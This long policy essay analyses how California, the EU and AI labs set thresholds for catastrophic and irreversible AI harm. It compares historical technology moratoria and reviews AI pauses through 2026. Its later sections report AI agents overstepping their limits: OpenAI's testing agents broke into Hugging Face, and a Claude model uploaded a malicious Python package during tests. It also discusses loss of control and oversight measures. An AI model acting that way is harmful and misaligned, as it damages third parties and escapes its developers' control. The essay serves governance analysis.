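California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a *catastrophic risk* mainly by the size of the harm. It means a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

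A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage therefore counts even if everyone affected recovers within a year, while the permanent loss of a small town's land records does not. A gradual loss of skill across a whole profession doesn't count either, because no single incident causes it.

California and Europe differ most clearly on the theft of a model. California requires a developer to report stolen weights if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not reportable on that ground, although it may cause harm later. In Europe, a company that has signed the Code must report such a theft within five days.

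Courts can apply a casualty threshold more easily than a test of irreversibility, because the number of people injured is usually a matter of record, while lawyers can argue for years about whether a disruption was irreversible. But legislators still have to choose the number, and they can choose different ones without any difference in the evidence about harm. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with more than 50 in California, though both states used $1 billion for damage.

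### OpenAI's "Critical" level

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the Code requires signatories to have one. In this way, governments have left companies to set some of the most important limits themselves.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses permanence to help decide which dangers to track. Among other conditions, a danger's severe harm must be either immediate or not feasibly repairable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then sets two capability levels for each tracked danger, "High" and "Critical".

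For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two descriptions:

1. Given suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

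A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

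Safeguards during development matter because some irreversible steps can happen before release. A thief can steal weights from a company that never meant to publish them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

Critical is a policy threshold because OpenAI chose where to put it. Suppose a model breaks into three of ten well-defended systems in a test. OpenAI has to decide whether three is "many" and whether the test systems resemble real ones. If the next version breaks into four, the danger has grown a little, but nothing in the world has to change suddenly. A self-reinforcing shift might begin well below that threshold if thousands of criminals get hold of a High model, or it might not begin at all if software companies fix the flaws first.

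OpenAI can also change its own rules. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers, and the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI also allows itself to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, even though the rival's release does not make OpenAI's own model any less capable of hacking, for example. To do this, OpenAI must say so publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully.

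### Lines that are too high or too low

Even if researchers knew exactly when a model becomes dangerous, a company should start building safeguards before that point, because they take time to build. Suppose a model's success rate in attacking test systems rises by 5 percentage points a month, serious danger begins at 50 per cent, and safeguards take four months to build. The company should start building them when the model reaches 30 per cent. If it waited until 80 per cent, the model would be dangerous for ten months before the safeguards were ready, while starting at 10 per cent would mean paying for them four months earlier than necessary.

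The company can recover from starting too early more easily than from having its model stolen during those ten months. But a very low threshold can also do lasting harm. A developer might halt a harmless project and lose its researchers to a rival with looser rules. If models keep crossing the threshold without incident, staff may also stop taking it seriously, much as Kopp and colleagues fear will happen with climate targets.

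To identify systemic risk, the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code warn, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, that this threshold may soon be too low. They wrote the Code for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years.

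A low threshold leaves fewer staff to supervise each model. The drafters want the Commission's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. That is enough for ten people per model if ten models qualify, but if 300 did, each person would have to supervise three. The drafters suggest raising the threshold, giving developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and considering thresholds based on what models can do.

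The same limit may also be too high, because developers need less computation each year to train an equally capable model. The Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model. Raising the limit would free supervisors from overseeing harmless large models but make them more likely to miss a dangerous small one, so changing the number alone cannot solve both problems. California's limit is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but does not count as a "frontier model" in California.

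### A proposed test for irreversible harm

None of these rules specifies when authorities should stop relying on repair and concentrate on prevention. Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint, proposes such a test and calls it the *Systemic Irreversibility Baseline*. A harm crosses the baseline if it meets three conditions:

- *Non-restorability*: nobody can bring the affected people or institutions back to a state that works as well as before, within a period that matters for policy.
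- *Relational depth*: the harm changes whom people trust, or the standing of institutions, across many decisions.
- *Distributional diffusion*: the harm spreads through networks faster than any central authority can correct it.

Duseja compared the AI Act with a risk-management framework from the American standards agency NIST, a British government white paper, and the incident-reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He concludes that all four work well for harms that authorities can detect, contain, trace to a source and largely repair, but could be more specific about when repair is not enough. This seems broadly right. The AI Act and the OECD use the same phrase about irreversible disruption of infrastructure to define a serious incident, and under both, such an incident leads to a report after the event. Article 7 of the AI Act comes closer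 to what he wants, although it treats reversibility as one factor among many.

The baseline sorts harms into four groups, each with its own response.

| Harm | Response |
|---|---|
| From a product, and repairable | ordinary remedies such as penalties and corrections |
| From a product, irreversible but local | strict liability, so the company pays even if it was not careless |
| From a product, irreversible and systemic | precautions built into the product |
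| From AI working as intended, such as job losses | retraining and economic policy |

The built-in precautions are human oversight that investigators can trace, limits on how uncertain a system may be before a person takes over, deliberate pauses that make users think, and labels showing where content came from.

Defamation is one of Duseja's examples. Suppose a chatbot invents a story that a teacher was dismissed for violence, with fake court documents to support it. The teacher wins in court, but parents in the town still avoid her classes. The harm is probably not restorable, and it is deep because it affects her standing with employers, colleagues and neighbours. But if the story stays within one town, it has not spread faster than anyone could correct it, so strict liability applies. If the chatbot produced thousands of such stories and they spread across social media, the harm would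 meet all three conditions and Duseja would require precautions.

The test works less well for the harm that worries Barnett most, the leak of a hacking model's weights. The leak meets two of the conditions, because nobody can recall the weights and copies spread faster than any authority can remove them. But it may not meet the condition of relational depth, since it need not change whom anyone trusts. It would then not count as systemic under the baseline, and since it is not local either, it has no obvious place in the table. The built-in precautions would not help much, because anyone with the weights can remove those precautions. Duseja designed the test for misinformation, defamation and job losses, and dangerous models would need a version that does not require relational depth.

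The test also has to apply to forecasts of what a product might do, because a regulator who waits until a harm has met the three conditions is too late to prevent it. Forecasts about trust are hard to check. Duseja offers a scoring guide so that different people reach the same classification. Researchers could test it by giving a dozen regulators the same 50 cases and measuring how often they agree.

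### How permanent a law is

The EU amended the AI Act within about two years of adopting it, which is some evidence against the claim that regulation is itself irreversible.

The Commission proposed the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act and considers the postponement of high-risk duties its most consequential change (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law delayed duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery by a year, to August 2028.

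The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late, which made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. Legislators learned this by trying to put the Act into practice. The episode fits Gibson and Tang's advice to treat a regulation as an adjustable investment.

Besides postponing a duty that nobody yet had to perform, legislators loosened one already in force, which is a harder test of whether a law is reversible. Since February 2025, companies had been obliged to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support their staff's learning. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

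The same amendment made other rules stricter. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A system is illegal if it is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. In the preamble, legislators justify the ban on non-consensual images partly by citing the "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims. The ban itself does not mention lasting harm, so authorities can enforce it without proving that a victim will never recover.

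White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes the same mixture of delayed duties, lighter requirements for some businesses, and new prohibitions. The law is therefore a counterexample to the claim that regulation cannot be undone, and to the claim that once industry complains, legislators can only loosen rules. It still supports the weaker claim that regulation is hard to undo completely. The EU delayed the high-risk duties without repealing them, and the Act's basic structure is intact. The amendment also arrived only six days before the first of those duties was due, when careful companies had already paid lawyers and engineers to prepare. They will not get that money back, although much of the work may still be useful in 2027.

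One case also cannot show how often bad rules survive. The EU had an unusually strong reason to act because its own standards were not ready. A merely inefficient rule might attract less attention. The US Congress, which passed few of its bills in 2023, might have left the original dates in place.

Delaying the rules for high-risk systems also has lasting effects. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) had announced a reporting duty for these systems from August 2026, but that duty probably has little effect until the rules that define them apply. The original Act also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that cut-off date moved with the deadline, a hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt unless its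 maker significantly changes the design.

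## The external-brake argument and the record of earlier technologies

The AI Act is an external brake. Some writers cite such brakes to conclude that no technology develops on its own, so society can always change AI's course. Others argue that society ought to restrain AI, or that ethical restraint has greater drawbacks than its advocates admit. The evidence for each claim is different.

### Three claims about brakes

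In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. They include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf gives the example of human cloning. In 1997 WIRED published an essay by a Microsoft executive who called the fear of clones a form of racism, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human since. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist applies the same reasoning to AI and says it is misleading to claim that AI will prevail regardless.

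These cases show that people can keep some tempting technologies from arriving. They do not show that people can stop any technology at any time, and Maas does not claim that they do. Many of his cases also have little to do with ethics. Infighting delayed the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles, and conflicts of interest within the French elite ended the country's hovertrains. A government that wants to restrain AI can't rely on similar conflicts to do so.

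The claim that society should restrain AI has milder and stronger forms. Green argues in *Ethics Is More Important than Technology* that technologists should be the first to judge whether their work benefits or harms society, and that external regulators must do it if technologists refuse. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) would give institutions a veto, modelled on export controls. Officials would list sensitive kinds of research, license transfers, audit how people use the technology, and cut funding to violators. The paper credits export controls with delaying China's advanced chips and slowing the spread of encryption. Encryption is a poor example, because the United States relaxed most of its controls around 2000, when strong encryption was already available abroad. The chip controls may have delayed Chinese developers, but they have not kept them from releasing strong open models.

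The psychologist Steven Pinker tells bioethicists to "get out of the way" of medical research in *The moral imperative for bioethics*, a Boston Globe article from August 2015. He cites an estimate that disease and disability took 2.5 billion years of healthy life worldwide in 2010. If a treatment would remove 1 per cent of that burden, each year of delay means the loss of 25 million healthy years, and the people who lose them never appear before an ethics committee.

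Pinker also argues that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, and that people can deal with foreseeable harms as they arise. His case therefore depends on harms being reversible. That assumption is reasonable for a drug, which doctors can stop prescribing, but not for a microbe that multiplies outside the laboratory. Pinker accepts protection against identifiable harm, but thinks patients and research subjects already have enough protection. In *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, a reply published the same day, the bioethicist Fernandez Lynch (2015) welcomes his suggestion that new advances should be acceptable unless there is strong reason to worry. In a later update, she says his command to "get out of the way" is too broad.

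*Ethics for AI* (2020) similarly warns that regulators who demand more of a machine than of a person making the same decision give up productivity, and possibly health and safety. If radiologists miss 10 tumours in 100 and an AI system would miss 8, a rule that no system may miss more than 5 would leave patients with the radiologists' 10. This is a good argument about single decisions, but it is less persuasive about a failure that would strike every hospital using the same system at once.

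### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. The instructor pointed out that this bacterium lives in the human gut and pressed Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped her plan. Berg later wrote that he deferred the work because several scientists feared that escaped bacteria might give people cancer. By 1973 other researchers had moved antibiotic resistance genes and frog DNA into *E. coli*.

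On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that altered bacteria might spread widely among people, animals and plants, and nobody could have recalled them. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

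Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume the research under rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and continuing to defer the most dangerous work, such as cloning toxin genes or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that make harmful products.

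Agreement became easier once participants realised that they could engineer bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory. In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required, for some experiments, a strain of which only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive. If 10 billion escaped, about 100 would live. The NIH also paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. Legislators proposed stricter controls, but none became law.

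Researchers' experience over the next few years indicated that the dangers were minimal, which allowed the NIH to amend its guidelines. This doesn't make the pause a mistake, because it delayed research only briefly while preserving the option to avoid an escape, and it gave researchers time to agree on safer methods. They then learned about the risk by doing the research under containment, which resembles a trial release more than a ban.

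### The ban on blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that governments declare it illegal to use lasers as weapons against people. Louise Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the weapons could do. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind soldiers than to kill them. The United States still opposed any new treaty on the subject in January 1995.

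Two products changed the debate over blinding lasers in 1995. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser for injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers. An American rifle-mounted laser, able to blind people permanently up to a kilometre away, was due for manufacture the same year. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser systems in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon said it supported a ban. Governments adopted one on 13 October, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. The Red Cross called it the first prohibition since 1868 of a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

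The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law article, describes this as the first ban on both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon. The protocol does not forbid states to develop or make such lasers, though an earlier draft listed production, in brackets, among the banned acts. Armies also kept the lasers they valued most, which were for measuring distances and guiding weapons.

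In this case, "irreversible" described the injury. The treaty defines permanent blindness as an "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision", according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation, told a 2022 seminar hosted by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, that this limit helped persuade reluctant states. As in the AI Act's rule on infrastructure, the word "irreversible" narrowed the law, so a laser that dazzles a soldier for ten minutes falls outside the ban.

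Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, cites the protocol as a precedent for banning a weapon before anyone suffers from it. The timing supports a more specific lesson, because governments ignored the danger while it seemed remote and agreed within months of seeing a sales leaflet. By then, the Red Cross had spent years gathering the evidence and drafting the wording.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

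The European Union applied a brake to genetically modified crops, which farmers elsewhere were already growing. It approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Opponents feared that modified genes would spread into wild plants and neighbouring fields, where nobody could remove them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

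The EU resumed approving GM crops, but mostly for import rather than cultivation. Since 2015 member states have been able to forbid cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so. The only GM crop that European farmers plant commercially is an insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain. European livestock still eat large amounts of imported GM soya. The restrictions kept GM crops out of most European fields but did not stop their use in Europe or their spread elsewhere.

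*The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (Park, McFarlane and colleagues, 2011) estimated that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more each year if they could grow GM crops wherever these offered an advantage. Spread over about 500 million Europeans, the higher figure is less than €2 a person, but farmers bear the loss. The estimate leaves out effects on consumers and the environment.

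In *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* (2004), Demont, Wesseler and Tollens applied option value to one crop. They estimated that Europe gave up benefits of about €169 million a year by not growing herbicide-tolerant beet. They still found the moratorium justified if the average household valued avoiding the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more. Pinker's complaint that advocates of restraint ignore its costs does not apply to this study, but the result depends on how much people value avoiding a harm that may never occur.

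Evidence from other countries has since addressed some of the fears. In 2016 the US National Academies reported in *Genetically Engineered Crops* that they had found no evidence that approved GM foods were riskier to human health than conventional ones. They also reported that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides used with some GM crops, which was a serious problem for farmers. Europe was slow to change its rules in response to this evidence, and the brake produced some lock-in of its own, because some of the rules' effects will outlast them. In 2012, for example, the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States.

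### The call not to create mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal Science. They asked researchers not to create such an organism, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell.

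The immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so it might miss mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not attack them either. If a mirror bacterium could feed itself in the wild, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away.

This case goes against the part of the Collingridge dilemma that says nobody can foresee the need for control while control is easy. The scientists could describe a specific danger because they already understood how immune systems work. Their proposal also gave up little, since research on individual mirror molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting drugs, could continue. But nobody yet has a mirror organism to sell or use in a war, so nobody has been strongly tempted to ignore the scientists' call.

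### Conditions that made restraint easier

The table compares the four cases with advanced AI on conditions that seem to have made restraint easier.

| | Few capable actors | Visible violations | Available substitutes | Low strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | yes, mostly publicly funded laboratories | partly, through colleagues and publications | weakened bacteria | low at first, but commercial value grew quickly |
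| **Blinding lasers** | a few arms makers | use, but not development | other military lasers | modest |
| **GM crops in Europe** | few seed companies, many farmers | yes, through genetic tests | ordinary seed and imported feed | commercial, not military |
| **Mirror life** | nobody yet | uncertain | individual mirror molecules | low so far |
| **Advanced AI** | few at the frontier, more within months | large training runs, if governments monitor chips | existing and specialised systems, for some uses | very high |

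AI meets the condition of having few capable actors only at the frontier, where a handful of companies train the best models. Open models catch up with these in less than a year.

Violations stay hidden unless someone builds a way to detect them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) discuss this treaty between states alongside the Asilomar meeting, which scientists had organised and held a month earlier. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it. Barnett's monitored data centres are meant to expose forbidden AI training. If dangerous models already existed, inspectors would also have to detect forbidden uses or check that the chips ran only approved models.

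Whether there is a substitute for more capable general models depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to read scans can use a specialised system, but a company that wants to automate all of its research has no comparable alternative.

AI clearly fails the test of low strategic value, but that condition only makes restraint easier and is not essential. Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, some with an ally's protection as a substitute. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet nobody has deployed it at scale. The group has also studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and Korzekwa (2023) summarises the lessons in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. People held back from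 something valuable in these cases, but none of the cases offered a company larger profits with each new version, as AI does.

Maas names several other features that helped people restrain earlier technologies and that AI has only weakly or not at all: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks coordinated bans would also be difficult, because AI shares few of the features that made earlier weapons bans possible.

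A restraint must also seem fair to those it binds. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one researcher's lesson for AI from that failure, which is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China might see a halt to AI training imposed today in that way. The same review notes that new technologies can briefly make ambitious agreements possible, although most such proposals fail.

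Timing may matter most. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology exists, people have the designs and can see the benefits. The four cases fit this pattern. The brakes on recombinant DNA, blinding lasers and mirror life came before wide use, while the brake on GM crops came afterwards and worked only within Europe. No one in any of these cases recalled something that had already spread beyond control. The record therefore supports restraint on AI systems that do not yet exist, but not the claim that development is never past the point of no return.

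### Restraint that leaves no trace

People may underestimate how often restraint works, because histories give more attention to arms races than to technologies that were never built. Suppose societies tried to restrain 60 technologies and succeeded with half of them. If historians record 27 of the 30 failures but only 9 of the 30 successes, restraint will seem to work a quarter of the time.

Someone who collects examples of restraint may also make the opposite error and include technologies that were too expensive or would never have worked. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, but warns against assuming after the fact that an abandoned technology was never viable. Mirror life could become an example. If no mirror bacterium exists in 2050, some people will credit the scientists' warning and others will say that nobody could have built one. To settle the matter, historians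 would need records of what laboratories and funders believed when they decided to stop.

The four cases cannot correct for either error. They are well known partly because scientists or governments announced their restraint in public, so they reveal little about unannounced decisions inside companies or armies. There are also too few cases to show which conditions made restraint last.

### Ethics as part of design

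The brake metaphor places ethics outside the machine. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Beyond Regulation* objects to picturing commerce as a torrent and ethics as a reed struggling in it, because this makes human values look better than they are. People also value money, competition and the excitement of invention. On this view, a company that rushes out a product is also acting on human values, and the dispute is about which values should prevail.

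In 2013, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, offered an alternative. It asks researchers and funders to consider a project's purposes and effects from the start. They should anticipate what might happen, question their own assumptions, include the public, and change course in response. For irreversible steps, the ability to change course matters most, because foresight is of little use if a team cannot stop.

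Engineers on SPICE, a British geoengineering project, planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground, to learn whether a much longer hose could one day spray particles that reflect sunlight. The water was harmless, but the funder required the project to pass a review that also considered where the research might lead. After the review the funder postponed the test, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project.

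The cancelled test shows that responsible innovation can stop a project, just as an external brake would. The two approaches differ more in how they affect the work before that point. At Asilomar, researchers made safety part of the experiment by designing bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A regulator who could only permit or forbid the original experiment could not have chosen this safer design.

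Critics of this approach reply that internal ethics yields to commercial pressure. The history of recombinant DNA gives them some support. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter calling for it. Cohen later said that Stanford would require companies using the patent to follow the NIH guidelines. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976.

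In early 1977, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene when a researcher, apparently by mistake, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the scientists kept working with the resulting bacteria after they learned of the breach, and only later destroyed them. Yi concludes that the commercial races of those years provide little evidence that anyone regulated the technology effectively. A single breach with no known harm is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows scientists putting a result ahead of rules that their profession had helped to write.

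The outcomes also depended on who was paying. A public funder backed the NIH guidelines and the SPICE review, and could stop researchers who ignored them. In 1976, critics pointed out that the guidelines did not cover privately funded work. The leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so an internal review panel has only as much power as management allows. A law can constrain these companies, but if regulators take over only after technologists refuse to judge their own work, as Green describes, they may be too late, because a company that skips the ethical review can publish a model's weights the same day.

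## What warnings and brakes have changed in AI decisions since 2023

Leading AI companies answer mainly to investors and customers, so outsiders who want a slowdown have mostly had to ask for one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The Institute also warned of a point of no return, asking whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Thousands of people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

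No laboratory stopped in response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was already training its next large model, Gemini, and in July Musk launched an AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter and describing OpenAI's existing schedule.

Competition explains the refusal to pause better than disbelief in the danger does. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The letter had asked every major developer to join a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody had a way to verify one, so a laboratory that stopped could not know whether its rivals had also stopped.

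Amodei (2026) gives another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. As in the dam example, waiting has value only if somebody learns something. But the letter had also proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Companies could have set up such audits for GPT-4, and the auditors would have had three years of practice by the time the models became dangerous.

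### Two statements and a withdrawn promise

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, that statement puts the burden of proof on developers. Neither call had led to a treaty or a ban by early December 2026.

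In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Competition is the reason given in the new condition, which would require Anthropic to pause in few situations. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has since said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a company in such a close race may never have a significant lead. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one developer does little good if another releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. But the original promise was valuable mainly in that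 situation, when keeping it would be expensive.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the August pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its most advanced reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI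 restarted the largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

A second warning came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework requires, and that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

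The slowdown was short. On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but give only a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). By then OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, so it went ahead with the release despite having confirmed the danger. This is consistent with its framework, which sets no minimum delay, but OpenAI itself ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them adequate.

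OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, lists the attack and the preliminary test results as separate reasons for its growing concern about increasingly capable systems. The attack best explains the two-week pause, which OpenAI spent repairing the kind of system that had failed. The test results seem to explain why OpenAI slowed Astra, since the framework prescribes that response.

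Anthropic's account of the same summer is harder to follow. Its models had also done damage during tests. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, as Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Yet according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic may have meant only that its guardrails made a wider pause in training unnecessary.

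The leading companies also signed a joint letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios calls "pacing" a blander term than "pausing" and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He calls the comparison imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Race officials can also penalise a driver who overtakes, but nobody could penalise a laboratory that sped up while OpenAI was repairing its systems.

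### Amodei's case for slowing down

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His September essay gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems began to speed up AI research drastically around that summer, and he fears this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

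Amodei gives no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, so this is a personal forecast. Even a persistent botnet would not be strictly irreversible, since owners can clean or replace their computers, though doing so across the whole internet might take years. The essay's more original argument is that researchers are learning so much from today's models about how AI goes wrong that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for a late pause on similar grounds. The same argument could always justify waiting a little longer, because researchers will learn even more from next year's models.

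Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
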